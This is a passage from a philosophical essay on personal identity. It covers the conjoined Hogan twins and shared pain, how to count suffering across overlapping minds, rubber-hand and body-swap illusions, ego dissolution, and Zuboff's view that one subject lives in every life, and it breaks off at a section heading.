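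The twins say they can talk to each other in their heads, as their family had long suspected. To test this, Cochrane proposes asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same instant. Repeated success would be very hard to explain by nudges and twitches.

Nobody who knows the girls takes them for one person. They quarrel over where to walk. Krista is allergic to canned corn and Tatiana isn't. One can sleep while the other is awake. When they fight, they slap each other, and then each reaches for her own cheek. One morning, when Krista had a grey sweatshirt and Tatiana a pink one, Krista told her mother, "I am just me," and Tatiana immediately said the same. The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg was struck by the contrast with split-brain patients, who each act as one person even though surgeons have separated the two halves of their brains, while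 the twins act as two people even though their brains are linked.

Different observers' reports that the Hogan twins share touch, taste and pain are consistent enough that something almost certainly passes from one twin to the other. The anecdotes about shared sight are more striking, but they have been tested less rigorously, and nobody has tested the claim that the twins converse silently.

### One feeling or two

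Suppose someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. Cochrane considers three descriptions. The girls might have one consciousness, with a single feeling of the stroke. They might have two sets of experiences that overlap, so that a single feeling belongs to both sets. Or they might have two separate sets, each with its own feeling of the stroke.

Cochrane rules out the first description, that the twins share a single consciousness, although he finds it surprisingly hard to refute. Their different personalities don't disprove it, since patients with dissociative identity disorder arguably have several personalities in one stream of consciousness. Sleeping at different times doesn't disprove it either, since some animals sleep with half of the brain at a time. He relies on the twins' control of their limbs. If only Krista can move a certain leg, then only she has the feeling of moving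 it, and a single unified consciousness could not both have that feeling and lack it. A sceptic could still say that "Krista" and "Tatiana" name two personalities with one consciousness, but Cochrane reasonably regards this as far-fetched.

The other two descriptions are much harder to tell apart. If the girls have separate feelings, the signal from Krista's cheek might reach her thalamus unconsciously and then fork, becoming conscious once in each brain. The twins' neurosurgeon explained their sight this way, comparing it to current in a wire that splits in two. Alternatively, Krista might have the feeling first, and it might then cause a matching one in Tatiana. In either case, the girls would say the same things as they would if they shared one feeling. Brain scans wouldn't settle the matter, because synchronised activity in two brains could be two matching processes or one large one.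 In principle, scientists could show that there are two feelings by changing the quality of Krista's while leaving Tatiana's as it was, but no existing technique is precise enough.

Another objection to the idea of a shared feeling is that how an experience feels depends on what accompanies it. The same shade looks lighter or darker against different backgrounds, and a single flash of light can look like two if the viewer feels two taps. So if the rest of Krista's experience differs from the rest of Tatiana's, it seems that no part could be the same. Cochrane answers with a musical chord. One twin might hear the note D with F sharp, a major third, while the other hears the same D with F natural, a minor third. The chords sound different, but a listener can still pick out what the D contributes. Cochrane admits that it is less clear what to say about the shades.

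His positive argument depends on where in the brain experiences occur:

1. The brain has no single place to which it sends everything in order to make it conscious.
2. Each aspect of an experience therefore occurs where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain does not generally make further copies elsewhere.
3. When something hurts Krista's right arm, her nerves and thalamus process some aspects of the pain before anything reaches Tatiana.
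4. So when both girls are conscious of those aspects, one piece of processing contributes to the experience of both, and that part of the pain is a single thing that both of them have.

Cochrane uses pain because much of its processing happens before and within the thalamus, whereas most visual processing happens afterwards. Pain also seems to reach both twins at once, while seeing through each other's eyes takes effort. For the second premise, he points out that damage to a particular site can remove one aspect of experience, and that stimulating a site, even in the thalamus, can produce one. Copying everything at each later stage would also be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what is already there. He mentions a man with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which registers where on the body a sensation is. The man couldn't say which part of his arm hurt, but he still felt something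 unpleasant between his shoulder and his hand.

The main objection is that the thalamus may come too early in the brain's processing for its signals to be conscious. Jesse Prinz argues that perceptual content becomes conscious only when the brain has organised it to a fairly high level and made it available to working memory, which he says requires stages beyond the thalamus. Tim Bayne thinks the parts of an experience become conscious only as a group. According to global workspace theory, content becomes conscious when many systems across the brain can use it. A bridge connects the twins' thalami, but each twin has her own working memory and workspace. If any of these theories is right, the girls may share only unconscious processing, from which each brain produces its own conscious pain.

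Cochrane replies that where a content is located is a separate question from what makes it conscious. Even if each girl's brain makes the pain conscious separately, both brains could be working on the same content. He thinks the signals between brain areas are just synchronised or reciprocal activity, which is too simple to carry a fresh copy of how the pain feels. He allows that one girl might be conscious of a mild pain while the other ignores it. He also concedes that if consciousness is just global integration, the twins can't share any consciousness.

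When two people read the same newspaper, there is one page but two readings. Cochrane thinks a pain is like the page, because what it feels like is already there in the processing, whoever draws on it. His opponents think a pain is more like a reading, so nothing hurts until a reading occurs. His evidence about damage and stimulation shows that particular sites are necessary for particular aspects of experience, which his opponents can accept. The patient with the damaged cortex still had the rest of his cortex, so his case does not show that the remaining sites could produce experience on their own. Cochrane concludes that the twins "probably share consciousness", pending scientific confirmation of what they can do. His argument makes sharing a serious possibility, but "probably" seems too strong while scientists still disagree about what makes any processing conscious.

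Other philosophers defend the general possibility that two people could share a single conscious state. On the Oxford University Press blog, William Hirstein calls this "mindmelding" and argues that suitable connections between brains could bring it about.

### Twenty or thirty

Utilitarians and others who add up pleasures and pains need to know how many there are. Roelofs and Sebo (2024), in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus*, ask how moral thinking should change if neurotechnology lets two subjects share a single feeling, or if some subjects already do. They find the question extremely hard because different examples prompt conflicting intuitions.

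Suppose a nerve link gives Ana and Ben one shared pain with a badness of 10. Ana also has a private pain of 4, and Ben has one of 6. Someone who counts by experience adds the three pains, 10 + 4 + 6, and gets 20. Someone who counts by subject gives Ana 14 and Ben 16, and gets 30. The difference could matter to a nurse whose last painkiller could remove either the shared pain or a stranger's pain of 15. She should treat the stranger if she counts by experience, since 15 is more than 10, but Ana and Ben if she counts by subject, since the shared pain then counts as 20.

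The two methods give different totals only if Ana and Ben share a single pain. If the link copies Ana's pain into Ben, there are two pains of 10, and both methods give 30. On Cochrane's own account, no available test can distinguish copying from sharing, so the nurse would have to base her decision on a fact nobody can discover.

Counting suffering by experience rather than by person has a strange consequence. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a separate pain of 10, and an engineer links their brains so that they share one pain of 10. On this count, the engineer has halved the suffering, but Ana and Ben each feel as bad as before, so neither is better off.

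Counting by subject runs into trouble when two subjects share nearly all their experiences. Suppose Ana and Ben share a pain of 100 and differ only in that each has a private itch of 1. Counting by subject gives a total of 202. If both itches stop and nothing else distinguishes the two subjects, only one subject remains and the total falls to 100. But stopping two faint itches can't halve the suffering. Counting by experience gives a more sensible fall, from 102 to 100. Someone could insist that two subjects remain even though their experiences are exactly the same, but then any ordinary head might contain two subjects, or ten, and each person's pain would count that many times over.

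Lewis's account of division, in which Lefty and Righty are already two people before the operation, leads to a similar problem. In *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, Javier-Castellanos (2021) imagines that Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines and that only Manuel is going to divide. Someone with one spare painkiller seems to have no more reason to give it to one than to the other. But if two people already have Manuel's migraine, giving him the pill would seem to help more people. A defender of Lewis could answer that the two people share one pain, so the pill would relieve no more pain if given to Manuel than to Jimena. Javier-Castellanos argues that this answer fails. If he is right, Lewis's account gives Manuel a better claim to the pill merely because he is going to divide.

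A mixed rule might count a shared pain twice when its subjects share little else and once when they share nearly everything. It would fit the intuitions in both cases. Between these extremes, the pain would need an intermediate weight that fell as the surgeons added fibres, even if the pain itself never changed. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right that the number of subjects can be indeterminate, this may be no worse than the alternatives, since counting by subject wouldn't give an exact total in such cases either.

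The sledging accident suggests that what is bad about a pain may not be what the twins share. Researchers distinguish the sensory side of pain from its unpleasantness, which they sometimes associate with a region of the cortex called the posterior insula. Krista felt the fall but said it hadn't hurt. If the sensation crosses the bridge and each girl's own brain makes it unpleasant, there are two instances of unpleasantness to count when both girls suffer and one when only Tatiana does. The two methods would then agree, even if Cochrane is right about the sensation. (The twins' emotions seem to be closely linked, which tells against a neat division of this kind.)

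We avoid much of the difficulty if we ask how badly off each person is, without adding across people. Ana is at 14 and Ben is at 16 whether they share one pain or each have their own, and nobody is at 20 or 30.

In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) thinks the problem goes far beyond linked brains, because minds in general blur into one another and large minds can contain many small ones. He suggests several ways to adapt utilitarian addition but finds none very promising, and for now he still counts whichever systems stand out most at each level.

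### People without a bridge

The twins' case falls far short of supporting Tomasik's picture of a single fuzzy whole. Living tissue connects the twins' brains, but not Ana's and Ben's. The fact that two things could be joined doesn't show that they are already one, or that it is unclear how many there are. If engineers dig a canal between two lakes and keep widening it, there may come a time when nobody can say whether there are two lakes or one, but there were definitely two before the digging started.

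Joining two brains threatens the depth claim, as the split-brain results already suggested, but only if enough fibres would turn Ana and Ben into one subject. No case, including the twins', has confirmed that they would. The twins have been connected since before birth and are still, on the best interpretation, two subjects. Their bridge is thinner than the corpus callosum, so their case can't show what a connection that thick would do.

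The fact that two minds could be joined would show that they aren't really separate only if joining them revealed a subject who was there all along. Zuboff thinks it would, because on his view there was only ever one subject. Nothing in the fibre-by-fibre case favours this over the ordinary description. Linking Ana's brain to Ben's would change what happens in both of them, so the ache Ben feels afterwards could be new to him.

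If Cochrane is right that one pain can belong to both Krista and Tatiana, then at least the number of pains and the number of subjects are separate questions. People often assume instead that two subjects must have two pains. Philosophers could no longer explain why people are distinct by saying that nobody can have anyone else's experiences. They would have to appeal to something larger, such as a whole set of experiences, or the memories, plans and preferences that go with it, and the twins still differ in all of these.

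The moral claim would also need the premise that no one has to respect a boundary that surgeons could remove. Few people accept this about national borders, which can also be removed, and the twins give little support for it. Each girl has a selfish reason not to slap her sister that Ana lacks with Ben, because she would feel the sting too, but this doesn't merge the twins' interests. One evening in a hotel restaurant, Dominus watched Krista bite into a chicken finger and Tatiana, who hadn't eaten any, burst into tears and call it yucky. Krista insisted that it was yummy and tried to push it into her sister's mouth. The twins may have shared one taste, but Krista's enjoyment of it did nothing to make up for Tatiana's disgust.

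## Body-swap illusions and the loss of the sense of self

When someone touches Tatiana Hogan, her conjoined twin Krista can apparently point to the spot, probably because living tissue joins their brains. Psychologists can make people without such a connection feel a touch on a rubber hand, using two paintbrushes. Some people completely lose the feeling of being a separate self on psychedelic drugs or in deep meditation. These findings suggest that the brain constructs the felt boundary of the self and sometimes gets it wrong. If so, people's conviction that they are separate from one another might be a similar mistake.

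### The rubber hand

The psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998. A participant hides one hand behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand in front of her. An experimenter strokes the hidden hand and the rubber hand with paintbrushes at the same time. Many people soon feel the strokes on the rubber hand and report that it seems to be theirs. If the strokes are out of sync, the illusion weakens or disappears.

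Researchers ask participants to rate statements about the experience from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They also ask where the hidden hand seems to be, before and after the stroking, and measure how far the answer moves towards the rubber hand. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand*, gave 124 people the standard procedure. On average, participants agreed only mildly that the rubber hand was theirs after strokes in time (0.9), and disagreed after strokes out of time (−0.7). The hidden hand seemed to move by 0.93 centimetres after strokes in time and 0.38 centimetres after strokes out of time.

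The usual explanation is that the brain has to work out which of the things it sees is its own body, and seeing a touch at the same moment as feeling one is normally an excellent clue. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, cite experiments in which the illusion vanished once the delay between the seen and felt touches exceeded 200 to 300 milliseconds.

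Brain damage can cause much larger errors. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, describe patients who insist that their left hand belongs to a doctor or a friend, and others who claim somebody else's hand as their own.

### Whole bodies

People can lose a hand and remain who they are, so an illusion about a hand may have little to do with the self. *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to produce an illusion involving the whole body. A camera filmed participants from behind, and a head-mounted display showed them their own backs, as if they were standing two metres in front of themselves. An experimenter stroked each participant's back while the participant watched the strokes on the display. Participants reported that the body in front felt like their own. The researchers then blindfolded them, moved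 them and asked them to return to where they had been standing. They overshot towards the virtual body, but only if the strokes they saw and felt had been synchronised. A mannequin's back also produced the illusion, but a block did not.

In the same year, Ehrsson (2007) stroked participants' hidden chests while they saw a stick moving just below a camera behind them. They felt that they were where the camera was. Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke (2009), in *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, compared stroking the back with stroking the chest in 21 men lying face down, with the camera two metres above them. Each man imagined dropping a ball and pressed a button when he released it and again when it landed. When the men's backs were stroked in time with what they saw, the imagined fall lasted 736 milliseconds, as if they felt closer to the floor, compared with 833 when the strokes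 were out of time. When their chests were stroked, timing made no reliable difference.

Critics replied that people may recognise a picture of themselves without feeling that the body in it is theirs. Pomés and Slater (2013), in *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, repeated the 2007 experiment in virtual reality with 30 men. Synchronous stroking made the men feel the touch on the virtual body, but the median rating for "It felt as if the virtual body was my body" was 3 in both groups.

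In *If I Were You*, Petkova and Ehrsson (2008) gave participants a mannequin's point of view by mounting two cameras at its eyes. A participant who looked down saw the mannequin's abdomen where she expected her own. After two minutes of seeing it stroked in time with strokes on their own abdomens, participants agreed that the mannequin's body felt like theirs. When the researchers then moved a knife across the mannequin's abdomen, participants' skin conductance, a sign of anxiety, rose more if the strokes had been in time than if they had been out of time. This was true even when the experimenter had stroked only the hands, which suggests the illusion extends beyond the stroked part. Replacing the mannequin with a green box of the same size did not produce this effect.

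In one version, the experimenter wore the cameras on a helmet and shook hands with the participant, who saw herself from the experimenter's position. The two squeezed each other's hands repeatedly in unison. One participant said, "I was shaking hands with myself!" The twenty participants reacted more strongly when a knife came near the experimenter's wrist than when it came near their own.

The participants still recognised themselves, and a jump in skin conductance is an alarm reaction, which people can have without believing they are in danger. The result also may not be entirely reliable. Of twenty experiments reviewed in *Human bodies in virtual worlds*, fourteen found that matching what people felt to what they saw changed indirect measures of ownership, but one body-swap study found no difference between strokes in time and out of time.

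### Trading places with a friend

*Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation* (Tacikowski and Ehrsson, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment that tested whether the illusion of swapping bodies with a friend also changes what people think they are like. Thirty-three pairs of friends first rated how well each of 120 adjectives described the other, from 1 to 9. They then lay on beds wearing displays that showed either their own body or their friend's from a first-person perspective. Experimenters stroked the participants' abdomens and legs, and participants saw the strokes either as they felt them or three seconds late. During each of the four combinations, participants rated themselves on thirty of the adjectives.

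When the friend's body felt like their own, participants' ratings of themselves moved closer to their earlier ratings of the friend. They also did worse on a surprise test of which adjectives they had heard. *Perceptual illusion of body-ownership within an immersive realistic environment enhances memory accuracy* reports that the drop in memory performance was smaller for people whose self-ratings had shifted in this way. Seeing the friend can't fully explain the shift, because participants also saw the friend in the condition with delayed strokes. But participants who guessed the study's purpose might have adjusted their answers to suit it.

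In Tacikowski and Ehrsson's new analysis, people saw delayed strokes on their own bodies, which made those bodies feel less like theirs. Their self-descriptions became more scattered, with wider gaps between groups of similarly rated traits (p = 0.017). However, people who felt more detached from their bodies did not have more scattered descriptions, which weakens the case that detachment caused the scattering. Swapping bodies also does not always change how people describe themselves. In *Effects of a virtual gender swap on social and temporal decision-making*, putting people into a virtual body of the other gender had no effect on how strongly they attributed gender-stereotyped traits to themselves.

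### Perception or suggestion

Lush thinks participants may be producing these experiences themselves, by picking up cues about what the experimenter expects and unknowingly changing their experience to match, as some people do under hypnosis. They would still really feel what they report. University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion* describes an earlier study in which Lush found that people already expect the usual results, including a weaker effect in the control condition, where the strokes are out of time. If so, that condition is a poor control for suggestion.

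Lush and colleagues therefore gave 353 people a hypnotisability test and the rubber hand procedure. Each extra point on the five-point hypnotisability scale was associated with an illusion rating 0.57 points higher and 0.58 centimetres more drift. The researchers also tried to change expectations by telling one group that out-of-sync strokes would produce the illusion, but participants apparently didn't believe them. The study shows a correlation, but not that expectations cause the illusion.

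Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that suggestibility accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings. Suggestibility predicted ratings equally well when the strokes were out of time, and when they subtracted those ratings, it no longer predicted the result. If suggestion produced the difference between the two kinds of stroking, the difference should have been largest in the most suggestible people, and it wasn't. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants had the illusion. In their reply, Lush and Seth (2022) still hold that suggestion explains at least part of the reports. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* found that the timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors.

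Recent experiments mostly support the view that the illusion is perceptual. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration* (2026), researchers measured how well thirty people could tell whether strokes were in time, separately from any tendency to answer "yes". Those who were better at this also had a sense of ownership that was more sensitive to timing (r = 0.51), which would be hard to produce by agreeing with everything. In *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity* (2025), a robot touched either the fake hand or the real one once the illusion had started. Compared with the control condition, people reported feeling more when it touched the fake hand and less when it touched their own. Neuroscience News' *rubber hand illusion* page also reports a 2025 study in which mice, which presumably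 weren't trying to please the experimenters, experienced a version of the illusion. A 2026 study on the same page complicates the perceptual explanation, because people with a less clear and stable sense of identity tended to adopt the fake hand even when the strokes were out of time.

Suggestion probably contributes to the illusion, but timing contributes more. How much suggestion contributes affects how much we can learn about perception from these experiments, but either way, a person's brain can make something that isn't part of her feel as if it is.

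### Losing the self

High doses of psilocybin or LSD can disrupt the sense of self much more than the rubber hand illusion does. Users report that the line between themselves and the world thinned or vanished, which researchers call ego dissolution. In 2016 Matthew Nour and colleagues published the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which measures this with eight statements, such as "I felt at one with the universe" and "I experienced a decrease in my sense of self-importance". Among 691 people who answered online, higher doses of psychedelics were associated with higher scores. The two statements quoted here describe different changes, since someone can become less self-important without feeling at one with anything. We therefore can't tell from the total score whether a person lost the feeling of owning a body, of being in a particular place, or only of being the centre of attention.

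Suggestion is also a bigger problem for these reports than for the rubber hand illusion. Volunteers in drug trials usually know within an hour whether they got the drug, and many have read what it is supposed to do. In 2020 the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues gave a placebo to 33 people who believed it was a psychedelic, in a room arranged like a party. Afterwards 61% reported some effect, and some said they had seen the paintings move. Ego dissolution depends on the dose, so it isn't just a placebo effect, but expectation may well shape how people describe it. A user could also have picked up the phrase "I became one with everything" before taking the drug.

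Some experienced meditators can enter the state on request, which makes them better witnesses in one respect. In 2015 Yochai Ataria and colleagues studied a man with about 20,000 hours of practice who could let his sense of a boundary weaken and then disappear while they questioned him about each stage. But he is only one case, and years of practice in a tradition that teaches no-self could also have taught him what to notice. A 92-item questionnaire designed by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Alex Gamma produced 1,403 usable responses from meditators in 57 countries, and Metzinger's book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on more than 500 written accounts of "pure awareness". Since the respondents volunteered, the survey can show how meditators describe such states but not how common they are.

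Metzinger himself noticed a difficulty with every report of a completely selfless state. Someone who says "I remember a time when there was no self" treats the episode as part of her own past, which seems to presuppose what she is denying. She might still be right, because people can remember an episode as their own even if nothing in it felt that way at the time, and brains routinely fit experiences into a life story afterwards. But then her memory differs from the original experience, and nobody else can check what that experience was like. These reports are therefore good evidence that much of the ordinary sense of self can disappear while experience continues, but weaker evidence that all of it can.

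### A model nobody recognises as a model

Metzinger's explanation is that the brain models the whole organism, much as it models the room. He calls this model "transparent" because people can't recognise it as a model from the inside, just as someone looking through a clean window doesn't see the glass. They therefore take what it represents to be themselves. He has compared the brain to a flight simulator that also simulates the pilot, and he wrote in *Being No One* (2003) that "nobody ever was or had a self."

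Blanke and Metzinger use the full-body illusions to look for the simplest version of this model. They think it needs only identification with a body as a whole, a location, and a point of view. It doesn't need control over one's actions, since people have the illusions while doing nothing. Some neurological conditions disturb all three elements. In an out-of-body experience, a patient seems to see her own body from above. In heautoscopy, a patient sees a second body of his own and may feel that he is in either one or in both. Patients sometimes report that it was as if "I were two persons".

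The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its atoms, but it explains why the chair tips over when someone leans back too far. According to Dennett, people and those around them tell stories about what they do, and the self is the main character of those stories. He imagined a machine that writes novels about a hero called Gilbert, whose adventures happen to match the machine's own, and argued that it would be a mistake to look for Gilbert inside the machine.

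Metzinger treats the inner self as an illusion, whereas Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity allows it to be a useful abstraction. Neither view implies that Ana and Ben are one person. Metzinger's account still has two organisms, each running a model of itself, and Dennett's still has two stories, just as two chairs have two centres of gravity.

### Zahavi's minimal self

The philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that Metzinger and Dennett have refuted only some kinds of self. In *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005) he argues that every experience is present to someone in a way it is present to nobody else. Ana feels her toothache, whereas Ben can only learn about it. Zahavi calls this feature "mineness" or "for-me-ness", and identifies it with a minimal self. Ana couldn't find this self as something separate from the pain, so Zahavi would expect Hume's failure to find a self among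 his perceptions. It also doesn't depend on telling stories about oneself, because a baby who can't do that still feels its own hunger.

The hardest cases for Zahavi are people who disown their own experiences, such as people with schizophrenia who say that a thought in their mind belongs to somebody else. Zahavi replies that they still find the thought in their own stream of consciousness, which is why it seems like an intrusion. This reply is persuasive for inserted thoughts, since a patient who wasn't aware of the thought from the inside would have nothing to complain about.

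Ego dissolution is more difficult for Zahavi. He can say that a user who felt at one with the universe lost her body's boundary and her life story, but that the experience was still present to her. Critics can ask what report would count against this. If every experience that someone remembers must have been someone's, his claim risks becoming a point about the word "experience" rather than about how experience feels. He would answer that we can notice that experience is present to us by attending to any ordinary experience, but people who attend carefully, including long-term meditators, disagree about what they find.

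Even if Zahavi is right that every ache has a sufferer, for-me-ness doesn't show how many subjects there are. Ana's ache is present to Ana and Ben's to Ben, but nothing in how either ache feels marks it as Ana's or Ben's. If the two aches feel exactly the same, both feel like "mine" in the same way. Zahavi therefore needs more than for-me-ness to show that they have two sufferers.

### Could separateness be a perceptual error?

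Researchers call the rubber hand an illusion because they can compare where the participant feels her hand is with where it actually is. They call the body swap an illusion for the same reason. The participant feels as if she is in the experimenter's position, but she is a different person standing somewhere else. If she and the experimenter were one subject, it would be much less clear what her mistake was. Calling the swap an illusion therefore assumes that they are separate subjects, so the experiment can't be evidence that they are one. The participant also never had any of the experimenter's experiences. She saw through a camera near the experimenter's eyes, but she felt every squeeze through her own nerves.

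Heydrich, Dodds and colleagues (2013), in *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies*, noted that earlier illusions had not affected people's sense of being a single self. They showed participants two virtual bodies and stroked both in time with the real one. People identified more with the two bodies and, in one version, felt more strongly that they had multiple bodies. Feeling that one has two bodies is far from feeling that one is two selves, or the same self as someone else.

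The illusions do weaken one reason for believing the depth claim. Many people believe the boundary is deep because they feel it vividly. Any animal needs to know which body to feed and which hand to pull away from a knife, so brains would probably produce this feeling whether or not the boundary was deep, which makes the feeling poor evidence of depth. The counting claim doesn't rely on it, since the two toothaches are unconnected however bounded Ana and Ben feel.

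The feeling of oneness is open to the same objection. If a drug disrupts the brain's model of where the body ends, the user will feel boundless whether or not she is. Many users come away certain that they have learned something, and the certainty may be part of the drug's effect. A simple test would be to ask someone who feels at one with the whole room what a person behind a screen is holding. Reliable answers would be astonishing evidence that some boundary was down, though perhaps only a boundary between two subjects' information. Without results like that, it is unclear why the drugged brain should be a better guide than the sober one, which at least keeps track of whose hand is whose. (Whether the feeling makes people kinder is a separate question.)

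Errors about the number of subjects seem possible. A patient with heautoscopy may feel like two people although, as far as anyone can tell, he is only one. If Schechter is right about split-brain patients, each patient contains two thinkers, and each thinker mistakes itself for the whole patient. In both cases the evidence of a mistake comes from outside the experience. Other people cannot see the heautoscopic patient's second body, and the split-brain patient's hand picks out an object that the patient denies having seen.

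For Ana and Ben to be wrong about being two people, there would have to be evidence of that sort. Ana's feeling no ache but her own isn't enough, because both sides expect it. Suppose Ana reads about a terrible toothache in an old diary, doesn't remember it, and concludes that the pain was someone else's. Her mistake is in her inference, not her perception, and the handwriting or a dental record could correct it. Someone who thinks that Ben's present ache is also Ana's needs comparable evidence, a reason to assign both aches to one subject although no memory or nerve connects them.

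## One subject in every life: Zuboff's awakening game and Kolak's open individualism

Arnold Zuboff, an American philosopher who taught at University College London until 2011, thinks there is good reason to assign Ana's and Ben's toothaches to a single subject. He calls his view universalism. He holds that an experience is mine if it is immediate, meaning that whoever has it feels it at first hand. Ben's ache is as immediate to Ben as Ana's is to Ana, so in Zuboff's view both aches are mine, yours and everybody's. He set out the case in a 1990 paper and expanded it into a book, *Finding Myself*, in 2025. Nagel, who had supervised his doctorate, wrote the foreword. People Who Read People's *Is your existence improbable?* (2026), a podcast interview with Zuboff, quotes Nagel's prediction that many readers will find the view "incredible, even outrageous". Nagel still considers the book an important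 contribution.

### Two brains in quarters

Zuboff, in *One Self*, dates the idea to 1961, when a school friend mentioned that Soviet scientists had tried to exchange the brains of dogs. Imagine that a mad scientist has taken your brain out of your head and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes feed both brains the signals yours would be getting if it were still in your head, so each has an experience exactly like the one you are having now of reading this page. Most people would say that there are two subjects on the table with matching experiences, just as there can be two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table.

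The scientist now swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so fast that the swap leaves no trace in the activity of either. It would be odd to say that you, or a quarter of you, moved to the far end of the table with it. You have presumably stayed where you were. The same reasoning applies to the second, third and fourth swaps, but after the fourth all your original brain matter is at the far end. If the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and exchanged them, everyone would have said that you moved too. The two procedures have the same result and differ only in their history. Zuboff finds it very implausible that history alone could determine which end of the table you are at. He concludes that there was one subject all along, having one experience in two brains.

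Zuboff compares the experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has one novel and one Huck. If someone cuts both copies down the spine and swaps their first halves, each copy is a mixture of the two, but the novel is unchanged. This comparison gave him a hope of immortality when he was a teenager. On this view, if a meteorite killed you mid-sentence and a duplicate of you elsewhere in an infinite universe went on reading, you would go on reading.

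One can object that history settles such questions for ordinary things. If shipwrights gradually exchange the planks of two sister ships, most people will say that each ship has stayed in its berth. If tugs instead tow each ship to the other's berth, the ships have changed places. Zuboff would answer that a ship or a brain can be half one thing and half another, but a subject can't, because someone either will or won't feel the next jab of pain.

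Parfit thought that conviction was false. Common sense says that identity is all-or-nothing, and also that it depends on things like brain cells and memories, which can change by degrees. Parfit and Zuboff agree that these two ideas are incompatible, but Parfit gives up the first and Zuboff the second. Zuboff therefore says that in a case like the Combined Spectrum, the subject survives every step, however different the person at the far end is. The brain swap can't show which idea to give up, since giving up either one removes the puzzle.

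The comparison with a novel is also open to question. An experience may be more like a reading of a novel than like the novel itself, as Cochrane's opponents say of the twins' pain. If a pain were like a novel, a scientist who tortured both brains in exactly the same way would cause only one pain, and unplugging one brain would not reduce the suffering.

### A concert and an evening's study

The brain swap involves experiences that are exactly alike, but Ana's and Ben's lives are very different. To extend the argument to them, Zuboff adapts Parfit's physics exam example. You want to hear a concert on the radio tonight, but you also have to study from dull audio tapes. You have a button that numbs your corpus callosum for a few hours. You send the concert to your right hemisphere and the tapes to your left, and press the button. What sort of evening will you have?

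If a stroke had destroyed your left hemisphere, you would have enjoyed the concert, and if it had destroyed your right, you would have suffered through the tapes. It is hard to see how either experience could stop being yours because the other hemisphere is active too. So Zuboff concludes that you will have both experiences, though each will falsely seem to be the only one you are having.

In the interview with People Who Read People, he adds two points. First, when the anaesthetic wears off, you will remember both the concert and the studying as yours, and he thinks reconnecting the hemispheres can only reveal that both were yours, not make them so after the fact. Second, doctors can put one hemisphere to sleep at a time, so you could hear the concert with one and then study with the other. Nobody would doubt that both experiences were yours, and he sees no reason why it should matter if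 they overlapped.

The appeal to memory is weak, because Jane's quasi-memory of Venice feels like a memory from the inside, though she was never there. The argument from the stroke is better, because it gives a reason to reject the premise that unconnected experiences can't have the same subject. The case for counting Ana and Ben as two relied on that premise.

But the concert and the studying share more than immediacy. They happen in one human being, and both continue the mental life of whoever pressed the button. A reductionist can say that this is why both are yours. Ben's ache doesn't continue anything in Ana's life. So the concert shows at most that a subject's experiences needn't be connected to one another, and some other relation may still be necessary.

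### What makes an experience mine

Zuboff thinks that an experience is mine because of its first-person character, that no other relation is necessary, and that anything having such an experience is therefore me. He asks how you know which of the world's conscious beings you are. You find that one being's pains hurt and the others' don't, and only later learn facts such as who your parents are and where you live. In the interview with People Who Read People, he describes this as reversing the usual view that an experience is mine because it belongs to me, as my hat does.

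Zuboff then asks what could change without the experience ceasing to be yours. You could be seeing different colours or having a wild dream. If you had eaten different meals over the past few years, your body would consist of different atoms, but we don't think our choice of meals determines who will exist afterwards. Zuboff concludes that all such details are inessential and that an experience is yours only because of its immediacy, which every experience has.

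People fail to notice this, Zuboff thinks, because each of them knows only one batch of immediate experience. He compares them to people who have only ever seen one red object and might suppose that anything red must also have that object's shape. He says universalism doesn't imply telepathy or a cosmic mind. Ana won't learn what Ben is holding behind a screen, because no nerves run between them. The one subject isn't a hidden thing, either. Saying that there is one self in all of us is like saying that many books are all examples of writing, which doesn't mean there is an additional book.

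The view also answers a puzzle that Nagel raised in 1965. A complete description of the world written without "I", "here" or "now" would include everything about Thomas Nagel and what he thinks, but it would still seem to leave out the fact that *I* am Thomas Nagel. Zuboff replies that there is no such fact, because the description already includes everybody's thought "I am this one", and all these thoughts are equally good. He says the same about time, since every moment is "now" to whoever is living through it.

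Zuboff seems right that the description leaves nothing out, but this doesn't require only one subject. Every place is "here" to the people in it, but Lisbon and Oslo are still different places. "Here" refers to a different place depending on where the speaker is, and "I" may work the same way. Zuboff could reply that he accepts that there are many organisms and denies only that any of them is exclusively me. But a philosopher who thinks there are eight billion people, each of whom correctly says "I", also denies that "I" belongs exclusively to one of them.

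The disagreement is about whether "mine" names a quality, like red, or a relation, like "next door". If it names a quality, all experiences that have it are mine in the same sense. If it names a relation between an experience and whoever has it, all experiences can be immediate even though different subjects have them, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Zuboff himself defines immediacy as the immediacy of an experience "for whatever is having it", which sounds like a relation.

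### The hard game and the easy game

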